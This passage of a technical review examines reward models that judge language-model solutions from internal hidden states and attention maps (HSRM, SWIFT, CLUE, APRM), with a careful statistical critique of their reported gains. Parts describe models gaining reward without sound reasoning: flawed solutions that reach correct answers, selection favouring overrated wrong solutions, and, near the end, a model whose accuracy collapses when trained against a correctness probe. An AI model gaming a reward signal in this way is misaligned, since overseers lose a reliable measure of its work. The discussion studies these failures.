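A small reward model usually identifies correct solutions better from hidden states than from text, probably because the language model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. In the most direct comparison, HSRM, an internal reward model with about 2 million parameters, matched or beat a text-based one with about 55 million in 15 of 16 settings. A text-based reward model with 7 billion parameters still did better on harder problems. Hidden states therefore seem to reduce the computation a reward model needs rather than provide information missing from the text.

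### Choosing among finished solutions

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same question, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Five of the eight earlier rollouts for Alice's question are correct, so picking one at random would return a correct answer 62.5 per cent of the time, while a perfect reward model would always return a correct one. On a full test, accuracy can be no higher than the share of questions with at least one correct solution among the N.

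The language model's weights don't change, so it can't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but selection can still favour solutions that the reward model overrates. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the text-based reward model Math-Shepherd-7B to choose among Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to puzzles about coin flips. Accuracy fell from 62.4 per cent with four solutions to 15.2 per cent with 64, presumably because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution with a high score.

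Best-of-N accuracy depends heavily on how good the language model is, so a second measure is useful. If each correct solution is paired with each incorrect solution to the same question, the within-question AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Alice's group has 5 × 3 = 15 such pairs. A reward model with an AUROC of 0.72 would order about 11 of them correctly, compared with seven or eight by guessing.

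### How HSRM works

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested their reward model on solutions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reward model scores a solution in four steps.

1. While the language model writes the solution, the system saves its last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. A blank line, or a full stop at the end of a line, marks a step boundary. The system also saves the state for the final token.
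2. A linear transformation shortens each saved vector to 256 entries.
3. A two-layer encoder, a small network with attention, lets the vector for each step draw on those for the other steps.
4. HSRM averages the resulting vectors and converts the average into a single score.

To train HSRM, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each training question and labelled each one by its final answer. The loss for a question is the average, over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, of

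log(1 + e^(−(score of the correct solution − score of the incorrect solution)))

A pair contributes 0.127 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher, 0.693 if the scores are equal, and 2.127 if the correct solution scores 2 points lower. Two correct solutions never form a pair, so the loss treats them as tied. Questions with only correct or only incorrect solutions contribute nothing.

This design suits best-of-N selection, which only needs a correct solution to rank first. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, it gave a best-of-8 accuracy of 85.9 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for a loss that ranks all the solutions in a complete order and 83.9 per cent for one that classifies each solution separately.

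### How well it chose

The 16 settings combined four Qwen3 models with four mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. The text-based competitor, EORM, processes the written solution with a two-layer encoder. HSRM also beat EORM in all six settings with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points.

HSRM did less well against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model used earlier to judge flawed positives. It nearly matched the 7B model on GSM8K but fell behind on the three harder tests, especially AIME. Training did not clearly favour either model, since the 7B model had learned from step labels for similar mathematics problems and HSRM had learned from solutions by the same language model it was tested on.

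Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about 100,000 times less computation per solution than the 7B model, which must process the whole text again. The advantage is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, though, because a language model with billions of parameters computes HSRM's input, as one does for Han and colleagues' reward model.

Much simpler rules came close to HSRM. Li and Zhu tried choosing the solution with the highest probability, the least uncertainty about its tokens, the shortest text or the fewest steps. HSRM beat the best of these rules in 12 of the 16 settings, tied in two and lost in two, but its average lead was only 0.6 points. This comparison favors the rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results. Still, in four settings the best rule used only the solution's length or number of steps, which anyone can count from the text,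 and HSRM's lead there was at most 0.6 points.

HSRM's ranking was also weak on harder questions. On MATH-500, its AUROC ranged from 0.537 to 0.597 across the four Qwen3 models. It was lowest for the 14B model, although best-of-8 accuracy with that model was 87.9 per cent. That accuracy must have come mostly from the language model rather than from HSRM's choices.

### A weak reader of text

Li and Zhu also varied the reward model's input while keeping its size roughly similar. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K.

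| Input | Parameters (millions) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 2.56 | 82.2 | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 2.12 | 86.1 | 0.691 |
| Hidden state at each step, last layer | 2.12 | 86.3 | 0.714 |
| Final hidden state, last four layers | 3.69 | 86.3 | 0.715 |
| Hidden state at each step, last four layers | 3.69 | 86.9 | 0.724 |
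| Text and hidden states, last four layers | 4.77 | 86.2 | 0.707 |

The reward model did hardly better than guessing when its input was text. The text does contain evidence of correctness, because GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems and a competent reader could check each calculation. But Li and Zhu trained the text encoder from scratch on solutions to at most 500 questions, so it had to learn both English and arithmetic from them. The hidden states came from a language model that had already learned both.

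An encoder that extracts almost nothing from the text alone would have little to add to any other input, which also explains why the combined input failed. Li and Zhu instead conclude that the hidden states already provide a strong signal and that the text only adds complexity. A capable text-based reward model might contribute more. Guo and colleagues found that combining their internal reward model with large text-based ones improved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of algebra questions, though not on MATH.

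Hidden states seem much easier to learn from than text. On GSM8K, HSRM reached an AUROC of 0.612 with only 25 training questions, while the text encoder reached 0.519 with the full training set. We would expect this if hidden states contain more usable information for a small reward model.

Other comparisons have used similarly weak readers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden states from a solution's first step predicted whether the solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier that used the text of that step scored 0.197 lower. It relied on TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are and ignores their order, so it could not have checked a calculation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states had a smaller advantage over TF-IDF, 0.118, early in the reasoning, before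 any answer appeared. It concluded that, across questions, hidden states do not beat every reader of the visible text.

Simple features of the text can predict correctness better than hidden states do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had language models write conclusions to logical arguments, then predicted whether the conclusions were correct. For a 4B model, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, so this result may not hold for mathematics solutions that are complete but wrong.

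Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the answer's text gave no clue to whether it was correct. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half did not follow. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave 0.887 without a probe. The model could partly distinguish the two kinds of conclusion, but its bias towards "yes" was so strong that its answer never changed. A competent reader of the premises could also have checked each conclusion.

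### Two simpler designs

SWIFT, which Guo and colleagues first called ELHSR, is the early linear design mentioned at the start of this report. It is even smaller than HSRM. It gives each token a reward as well as a weight, and scores a solution by the weighted average of the rewards.

Liang, Li and colleagues designed CLUE, which trains no parameters, for models that write out their thinking before a final answer. They described it in *CLUE* (2025) and published a revised version of the paper as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026).

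1. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of the thinking from those at the end, in every layer.
2. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct solutions, and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones.
3. It classifies a new solution by which average its own difference is closer to.
4. To choose among solutions, it ranks them by their distance from the average for correct ones.

| Method | Input | Parameters and training data | Main result |
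|---|---|---|---|
| HSRM | Last-layer hidden state at each step | 2.1 to 3.4 million; 64 solutions to each of 20 to 500 questions per test | Matched or beat a text-based reward model of about 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 settings |
| SWIFT | Hidden states from all layers at every token | 0.18 to 0.30 million; eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions per test | 57.5% on MATH, compared with 52.9% for the best text-based reward model |
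| CLUE | Change in hidden states during the thinking | None; two averages from 20,000 labelled solutions | 70.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a majority vote |

CLUE's result comes from a 1.5B model that wrote 64 solutions to each question. A majority vote among the 16 solutions that CLUE ranked highest scored 70.0 per cent, and a vote among all 64 scored 56.7 per cent, a difference of four questions on the 30-question test. CLUE was less reliable when it picked a single solution. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, its first choice among Polaris-4B's solutions was correct 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for a solution picked at random.

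SWIFT provides the best evidence here that hidden states can beat a capable text-based reward model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned EurusRM-7B, a text-based reward model, on their own datasets and on solutions by the models they tested. The percentages below are averages over three language models and over selection from 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

| Test | Fine-tuned EurusRM-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
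| GSM8K | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MATH | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 63.7 | 71.7 |

SWIFT also outperformed EurusRM-7B on MATH when its hidden states came from Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the size of EurusRM-7B, so model size doesn't explain these results. But EurusRM-7B may be worse at mathematics than the models whose solutions it scored, or its fine-tuning may not have made full use of its ability. A fairer test would fine-tune each language model as a text-based reward model for its own solutions, so that both reward models used the same kind of hidden states.

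### Hidden states from a model that did not write the solution

If hidden states contained information about a solution that its text lacked, the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution should be better for judging it than another model's. Liang and colleagues tested this by having one model read another's solutions and applying CLUE to the reading model's hidden states. When Nemotron-1.5B read solutions by DeepSeek-7B, CLUE reached 80.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with a baseline of 76.7 per cent. When Polaris-4B read solutions by Qwen3-4B, CLUE reached 83.3 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent using Qwen3-4B's own hidden states.

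Each gain is only one question out of 30, so the experiment doesn't show that the other models were better, but it does suggest that the original hidden states aren't necessary. Nemotron-1.5B read only the text of DeepSeek-7B's solutions, so CLUE was in effect a text-based reward model built on a 1.5B language model. Liang and colleagues attribute the success of Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B to reinforcement learning, which exposed them to both correct and incorrect attempts.

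In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about predictions made before a model writes its solution. They trained probes on hidden states for the question alone to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. In mathematics, another model's hidden states worked as well as the model's own, even on questions that only one of the two models got right. In factual recall, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 per cent on such questions, perhaps because they reflect whether that model has memorised the fact. Because the probes used only the question, the experiment doesn't test whether hidden states help to find mistakes in a solution.

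### Do answer states contain traces of the thinking?

In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a long deliberation and then a shorter solution for the user. Li and Zhu trained one version of HSRM on hidden states from the whole text and another on hidden states from the solution alone, and tested both on MATH-500.

| Model | Hidden states used | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
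| Qwen3-1.7B | Whole text | 82.0 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 83.7 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole text | 86.3 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 87.0 | 0.884 |

For Qwen3-4B, AUROC rose a lot, but accuracy rose by less than one point. The means and standard deviations are exactly consistent with three training runs tested on 100 questions. The AUROC leaves out questions where all eight solutions were correct or all eight were wrong. These were probably most of the questions for such a strong model, so the AUROC of 0.884 may depend on only a few.

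Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the thinking often reflect a temporary doubt or a mistake that the model later corrects, whereas those in the answer come after the corrections. Alternatively, HSRM's averaging may dilute the few informative steps at the end of a long deliberation.

The answer's hidden states could contain information about the thinking, since they depend on all the earlier text. Suppose Qwen3 gets 55 for Alice's question, writes that this may be wrong, and then confirms it by a second method. The answer might present only the first method, but its hidden states could still reflect the doubt or the confirmation.

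The results don't show whether this happened. Text-based judges can also do better without the thinking. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 11 to 16 points more accurate at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect when it saw only the answer than when it saw the full text. HSRM's improvement may come from leaving out distracting material. To find out, one could remove the thinking, have Qwen3 process the question and answer again, and train HSRM on the new hidden states. If the AUROC fell well below 0.884, the original answer states probably contained useful traces of the thinking.

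### Correct answers and sound reasoning

HSRM, SWIFT and CLUE learn from labels that depend only on the final answer, and best-of-N tests also score only the final answer. For Alice's group, HSRM's loss would compare each of the five correct rollouts with each of the three wrong ones, but never a sound rollout with a flawed positive. If HSRM then chose a flawed positive, that choice would count as a success in the test.

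Some of these reward models may still give flawed positives lower scores, but slight evidence suggests that SWIFT concentrates on the final answer instead. In the examples Guo and colleagues examined, the tokens with the most extreme weighted rewards included numbers, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the end-of-response marker.

FlawedPositiveBench would test this directly. Other models wrote its solutions, but running a language model on their text would produce hidden states, as in the experiment with Nemotron-1.5B. The AUROC for ranking sound solutions above flawed ones would then show whether the reward model detects anything about the reasoning beyond whether the answer is correct.

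## How does the attention process reward model work, and what did it achieve?

The attention process reward model (APRM) scores each rollout from hidden states and attention maps, and training adds a small multiple of that score to the rollout's advantage. In Han and colleagues' experiments, APRM raised the share of problems a model solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. APRM probably does produce a small gain, but each comparison uses only one training run with APRM and one without, and almost four-fifths of the average gain comes from two tests with 70 problems in total. APRM learns only from whether final answers are correct, so its training does not teach it to prefer sound reasoning to flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

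### From hidden states to a score

APRM takes two inputs from the language model that wrote the solution: the last layer's hidden state for every token, and a single attention map averaged over all the heads in the last K layers. Han and colleagues do not give the value of K. APRM turns these inputs into a score in five steps.

1. For each token, it averages the hidden states of the tokens that the token attends to, weighted by the attention map. A small network combines this average with the token's own hidden state.
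2. It condenses the tokens into 64 vectors called concepts. Each concept is a weighted average over the whole text, and APRM learns how to set the weights.
3. It builds a graph of the concepts by calculating how strongly the tokens in one concept attend to the tokens in another. For each concept it keeps the 16 strongest links and rescales them to add up to one.
4. An eight-layer graph attention network updates each concept's vector using the vectors of other concepts. A stronger or weaker link changes both the weight that one concept gives another and the size of the contribution that passes between them.
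5. It takes the average and the maximum of the 64 final vectors, and another small network converts these into one number.

A hypothetical text of three tokens shows how the third step works. The first token attends only to itself, the second attends equally to the first two, and the third attends to all three with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Concept P mostly represents the first token, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across the three tokens. Concept Q mostly represents the third, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. To find the link from Q to P, APRM multiplies each attention weight by Q's weight for the attending token and P's weight for the attended one, then adds up the results. The link from Q to P is 0.335, while the link from P to Q is only 0.143, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

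The graph is much smaller than the attention map. For an 800-token solution, the map has 640,000 entries, nearly half of them zero, while the graph has at most 64 × 16 = 1,024 links. The concepts are whatever groupings APRM learns that help it rank solutions, and their meanings are not set in advance.

Despite its name, APRM produces one number for the whole solution, so it can't show which step went wrong. An ordinary process reward model scores each step.

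### Learning to rank solutions

Han and colleagues trained APRM before reinforcement learning began. They collected 10,000 questions, 7,000 from the DAPO mathematics problems and 3,000 from the harder levels of MATH. The language model wrote several solutions to each question, and an answer check labelled them correct or incorrect. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question, the main loss is

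ranking loss = max(0, 0.2 − (score of the correct solution − score of the incorrect solution))

If the correct solution leads by 0.05, the loss is 0.15. Once the lead reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

A second, counterfactual loss has the same form and margin, but compares a correct solution with a copy that has a perturbed attention map. The perturbation drops tokens, permutes them or adds random noise. This loss has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for the ranking loss.

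### Adding the score to the advantage

During reinforcement learning, APRM scores every rollout in a group, and the training method adds the centred score to the advantage it has already computed:

new advantage = original advantage + β × (score − mean score of the group)

The coefficient β sets how much the internal score counts. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.3 for Qwen3-1.7b-Base and 0.1 for Qwen3-4b-Base. As an invented example, suppose APRM gives the sound rollouts for Alice's question a score of 0.6, the flawed positives 0.2 and the wrong ones −0.3. The group's mean score is then 0.1625, and with β = 0.3 the advantages change as follows.

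| Rollouts | Number | Score | Original advantage | Added by APRM | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 3 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.131 | 0.906 |
| Flawed positive | 2 | 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.011 | 0.786 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | −0.3 | −1.291 | −0.139 | −1.430 |

Sound and flawed rollouts no longer tie, but training still reinforces both. The flawed rollouts' share of the group's positive advantage falls only from 40 to 37 per cent. Training would discourage a flawed positive in this group only if its score were about 2.6 below the mean. By comparison, FAPO's default penalty would reduce the flawed positive's advantage to zero. With β = 0.1, the gap between sound and flawed rollouts would shrink from 0.12 to 0.04.

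Han and colleagues retrain APRM regularly, apparently every 50 steps, to keep up with the language model's changing weights. They use new rollouts and the same two losses. They note that each retraining changes the scale of the scores. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, but the APRM term isn't normalized this way, so the same β can have a stronger or weaker effect after retraining.

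### Does the score depend on attention?

To test whether APRM uses attention, Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the attention summaries while keeping the hidden states fixed. They measured ranking accuracy, which is essentially the within-question AUROC described earlier, as a percentage.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APRM for Qwen3-1.7b-Base | 78.55 | 62.54 |
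| The same, without the counterfactual loss | 76.43 | 76.16 |
| APRM for Qwen3-4b-Base | 85.33 | 75.72 |

Han and colleagues conclude from the large drops that APRM uses the structure of attention to rank solutions, but the middle row suggests that the drops result from the counterfactual loss. Without that loss, shuffling cut accuracy by only 0.27 points, so that version hardly used the arrangement of attention, yet its accuracy was only 2.12 points below the full model's. The counterfactual loss explicitly trains APRM to react to permuted attention maps, which are very similar to the shuffled ones in the test. The test therefore shows that this training worked, but not that attention supplied most of the information about which solutions were correct.

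Even the two-point difference may be partly luck. APRM's 78.55 per cent accuracy comes from a version with 64 concepts and eight graph layers. Versions with 16, 32 or 128 concepts, or with four, six or 12 layers, scored between 72.31 and 73.38 per cent. It would be odd for both halving and doubling the number of concepts to lower accuracy by at least five points when the six alternatives differ from each other by only about one. The chosen version may have had a fortunate training run or more careful tuning than the others. Training each version several times would settle this.

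A separate comparison on a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, gives better evidence for attention. Han and colleagues trained three reward models with about 44 million parameters each.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, mathematics (%) | Ranking accuracy, code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.93 | 75.56 |
| APRM without the graph attention network | 90.95 | 75.31 |
| Simple network using only hidden states | 84.39 | 71.42 |

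The graph attention network, the most elaborate part of the design, added less than one point. Without it, APRM still beat the simple network by 6.56 points on mathematics and 3.89 on code. However, the simple network lacked both the attention map and the pooling into concepts, so either could explain the difference. A cleaner test would replace every attention map with a uniform one and leave the rest of the design unchanged.

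### Does it recognise better reasoning?

Han and colleagues correlated APRM's scores with the ratings GLM-5.1 had given the same solutions for the residual information test, analysing correct and incorrect solutions separately. The results for correct solutions are the most relevant to textual reward aliasing. Among these solutions, the correlation with overall quality was 0.399 for the 1.7B model and 0.355 for the 4B model. The correlation with length was close to zero (−0.082 and −0.027), so APRM was not simply favouring short solutions.

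This is a moderate relationship. If scores and ratings both followed a bell curve, APRM would give the higher-rated of two random correct solutions the higher score about 63 per cent of the time for the 1.7B model and 62 per cent for the 4B model. The result is still somewhat encouraging, because APRM was not trained on ratings. Solutions with wrong answers may have more errors in their steps, and by learning to detect those errors, APRM could have learned to detect some of the same kinds of errors in correct solutions.

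But these correlations combine solutions to different questions, whereas reinforcement learning compares only solutions to the same question. All the solutions to an easy question may get high scores and high ratings. That would raise the correlation, but subtracting the group's mean would remove the effect from training. The residual information test adjusted for the question, but it mixed correct and incorrect solutions. Neither analysis shows how often APRM ranks a sound solution above a flawed positive for the same question.

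The other diagnostics provide even less evidence about this. Han and colleagues averaged the concept graphs of 600 solutions and found different patterns for correct and incorrect ones. Some difference was expected because they had trained APRM to separate the two groups. The patterns also varied between models. Correct solutions had stronger links across a broad range of concepts for the 1.7B model, but a more selective pattern for the 4B model. They also print four pairs of solutions to show that APRM favours valid reasoning. In one pair, the higher-scoring solution uses the right trigonometric relation, while the other relies on a faulty approximation. But in all four pairs, the lower-scoring solution also has the wrong answer, so checking the answers would have ranked them the same way.

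### Results of training

Han and colleagues compared models trained with and without APRM on four mathematics tests: AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem. Avg@8 is the share of these solutions that are correct, and pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Alice's question, with five correct rollouts out of eight, would contribute 0.625 to avg@8 and 1 to pass@8.

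They added APRM to GRPO and to two related methods, GSPO and GPG. GSPO measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version for each whole solution rather than each token, and GPG uses a simpler update rule. The table gives averages over the four tests, in per cent.

| Model and method | Avg@8 without → with APRM | Pass@8 without → with APRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b-Base, GRPO | 33.36 → 34.80 | 52.62 → 55.97 |
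| Qwen3-1.7b-Base, GSPO | 33.20 → 34.19 | 52.82 → 54.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7b-Base, GPG | 34.46 → 35.04 | 54.41 → 58.13 |
| Qwen3-4b-Base, GRPO | 45.46 → 45.70 | 61.68 → 65.06 |
| Qwen3-4b-Base, GPG | 46.41 → 47.02 | 63.93 → 65.84 |

APRM raised pass@8 by an average of 2.88 points but avg@8 by only 0.77. For comparison, switching from GRPO to GPG without APRM raised pass@8 by about two points and avg@8 by about one.

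A larger gain in pass@8 means that correct answers were spread over more problems. The 4B model with GRPO shows this most clearly. It produced almost the same number of correct solutions, but the share of problems it solved at least once rose by 3.38 percentage points. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better and more varied solutions. The extra variety would help someone who can check answers or has a good reward model to choose among them, but would make little difference to someone who asks for a single solution.

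The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-2B with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that leaves out all-correct groups. Adding APRM raised average pass@8 on the mathematics tests from 69.71 to 74.49 per cent and avg@8 from 56.47 to 57.81 per cent. They then trained a separate APRM on 3,000 programming problems. On two programming tests, average pass@8 rose from 53.42 to 56.38 per cent and avg@8 from 37.80 to 39.44 per cent. The method therefore worked for programming as well as mathematics, although the experiment doesn't show that an APRM trained on mathematics can judge code.

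Han and colleagues describe a tendency towards shorter solutions, but median length fell in only three of the five comparisons and rose in the other two. The changes ranged from −17 per cent (the 4B model with GPG) to +22 per cent (the 1.7B model with GRPO), and the average change was less than 1 per cent.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

The gains on the two smaller tests amount to very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points, and AMC has 40, so each is worth 2.5. On AIME, the pass@8 gain was two problems in four of the comparisons and one problem in the fifth. On AMC, it was three problems in one comparison, one problem in three others, and zero in the fifth. Because all four tests are weighted equally, AIME and AMC account for 78 per cent of the average gain of 2.88 points. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench alone, the average gain was 1.25 points.

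Pass@8 is also noisy, because a single set of eight solutions determines whether each problem counts as solved. If a model had an even chance of solving each of ten AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, and the outcome were certain for the other 20, its pass@8 score would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points across repeated tests. The difference between two such models' scores would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is more than two problems.

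Differences between training runs add to this noise. Han and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals for these results, so one must look elsewhere for an estimate of the variation. Several works on similar methods trained each model three times and measured accuracy averaged over several mathematics tests:

- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44 points for GRPO with two sizes of model.
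- The three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) scored 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 per cent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40 points.
- *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found 0.90 points for a 0.6B model and 0.20 for a 4B model, but 5.10 points for the 4B model on AIME alone.

If the standard deviation of APRM's avg@8 results were 0.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Most of the individual avg@8 gains would then be within ordinary variation, but the average gain of 0.77 points over five comparisons would be 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence of an effect. If the standard deviation of the results were 0.9 points, the average gain would be only 1.4 times its standard error.

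Other evidence is less favourable. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO changed AIME pass@8 by +0.2, +1.2 and −1.0 points in three pairs of training runs, so the apparent winner depended on the random seed. The paper estimated pass@8 from 256 solutions per problem, which removes most of the testing noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, measured a much larger standard deviation between runs, about 5 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take 44 runs of each method.

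The choice of β probably also inflated the gains. Han and colleagues compared five values of β for the 1.7B model with GRPO, using three of the tests from their main results. The averages over those tests, in per cent, are as follows.

| β | Avg@8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 35.4 | 54.5 |
| 0.1 | 36.4 | 57.7 |
| 0.2 | 35.6 | 55.5 |
| 0.3 (chosen) | 36.9 | 58.1 |
| 0.4 | 35.6 | 56.7 |
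| 0.5 | 35.5 | 53.6 |

At β = 0.3, the gain over ordinary GRPO is 3.5 points on pass@8 and 1.5 points on avg@8. Averaged over all five values of β, the gains are 1.8 and 0.6 points. Han and colleagues argue that results vary this way because small values underuse the internal score and large ones give it too much influence. This doesn't explain why 0.2 did worse than both 0.1 and 0.3, but random variation of a few points would.

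The best evidence that APRM helps is that average pass@8 rose in all five main comparisons and both further experiments. If APRM had no effect, seven rises out of seven would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. That calculation doesn't allow for choosing β on the test problems, but four of the five β values tested beat ordinary GRPO on pass@8. A real gain therefore seems more likely than not, though probably smaller than 2.88 points.

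In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) also found reason for caution when they retested published reasoning models under uniform conditions. Reinforcement learning on models that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning gave few statistically significant gains, and some published improvements disappeared. Gains from training base models, which APRM's main experiments used, held up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs for small tests such as AIME.

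### What produced the gain?

Even if the gain is real, the experiments don't show that it came from information in the internal states. Han and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning with a random score, a shuffled score or a score based only on hidden states. They compared their model with the simple hidden-state network only on ranking accuracy, and a reward model that ranks solutions better may not train a better language model.

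A random score would be a useful control because random rewards alone can sometimes improve a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on fixed sets of arithmetic solutions with randomly assigned rewards. A checkpoint from the end of the first stage of pre-training gained 0.6 points on average when trained on its own solutions. A slightly later checkpoint, from after the training data had shifted towards selected, task-focused material, gained 13.7 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that some random updates reinforce useful behaviour that the model can already produce but seldom does.

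This may matter less for APRM, because its baseline models already learned from correct rewards and had probably made most of the easy gains. Still, adding random numbers to the advantages could change how varied a model's solutions are, and pass@8, which benefits from variety, improved most. One could run this control by shuffling APRM's scores among the rollouts in each group, which would keep the scores' size and spread but remove their connection to the solutions.

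The experiments also lack a strong reward model that reads text. The only text-reading method tested, FAPO, scored below ordinary GRPO on average pass@8, by 3.65 points for the 1.7B model and 1.37 for the 4B model. Ding and colleagues had found that FAPO beat an ordinary outcome reward on all six of their tests. The difference might come from the smaller models or from how Han and colleagues set up FAPO. Whatever the cause, beating this version of FAPO is weak evidence that internal states are better than text.

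### Does APRM address textual reward aliasing?

APRM can give different scores to two solutions that an outcome reward treats alike, as in the example with Alice's question. But it is not trained to base that difference on the quality of their reasoning. Like HSRM's loss, the ranking loss never compares a sound solution with a flawed positive. The counterfactual loss treats the attention map behind a flawed positive as a good example.

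The ranking loss can even work against APRM's purpose by penalizing low scores for flawed positives. Suppose APRM had detected the errors in the two flawed rollouts for Alice's question and scored them at −0.2, while the wrong ones scored −0.3. The lead of 0.1 would be less than the required 0.2, so training would raise the scores of the flawed rollouts or lower those of the wrong ones. The loss lets a flawed positive score lower than a sound solution only if it keeps the required lead over the wrong answers.

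The algorithm also leaves out the APRM term when all the rollouts in a group have correct answers or all have wrong ones, which is when an outcome reward is least informative. In the earlier FAPO example of six sound and two flawed solutions, GRPO with APRM therefore gives all eight an advantage of zero, just as an outcome reward does. If the term were active, the invented scores would give sound solutions an advantage of +0.03 and flawed ones −0.09. These advantages would be much smaller than FAPO's but would have the right signs.

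Such groups become common as a model improves. If a model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of its groups of eight will have only correct answers. Han and colleagues don't explain why they switch the term off. One plausible reason is that the internal score alone would guide the update in these groups, so the model could learn to raise that score without improving its answers.

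Finally, the training results measure accuracy and length, but not the quality of reasoning. Han and colleagues report that the average APRM score rose during training, which they interpret as better reasoning. But training rewards a higher score, so the score would rise whether or not the reasoning improved. Human readers or an independent judge could check this by measuring the share of flawed positives among correct solutions from models trained with and without APRM, as Ding and colleagues did for FAPO. If APRM reduced that share, it would be evidence that an internal score helps with aliasing even when its labels come only from final answers.

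### Was APRM the first of its kind?

Han and colleagues describe APRM as "the first to directly supervise a model's internal signals". Read broadly, this is wrong, because Reinforced Attention Learning, a February 2026 method they mention in their own review of earlier work, directly optimises a model's attention. Internal reward models are older still. Guo and colleagues published SWIFT in May 2025, and Du and colleagues followed in September with a classifier that scores latent thoughts.

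Those two designs mainly choose among a model's attempts or improve them, without changing the model's weights, but others had already used internal signals in reinforcement learning. The closest precedent is *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which computes a reward from the hidden states of the model in training, adds it to the advantage for mathematics problems, and regularly updates the reward with new rollouts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on hidden states as rewards to reduce false claims. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct rollouts for having similar hidden states.

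Earlier papers had also used attention as a training signal. *AttnPO* (2026) uses certain attention heads to judge which reasoning steps are essential, and *Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards a model that works with images for attending to the image at the steps that depend on it.

A narrower claim may still hold, because none of these methods trains a reward model on both hidden states and attention maps and then uses its score in reinforcement learning for written reasoning. No independent replication of APRM appears to have been published. Han and colleagues provide a code repository, and the reward model is small, so other groups should be able to repeat the 1.7B experiments with several random seeds and a shuffled score.

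## What happens when other internal scores are used for training?

Other internal scores have improved training in several experiments, but a score that predicts correctness well can still be a bad reward. In one small arithmetic experiment, a probe separated right from wrong solutions almost perfectly, yet accuracy fell by more than half once the probe supplied the reward. Keeping an answer check in the reward prevented the drop.

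### What a correctness probe may measure

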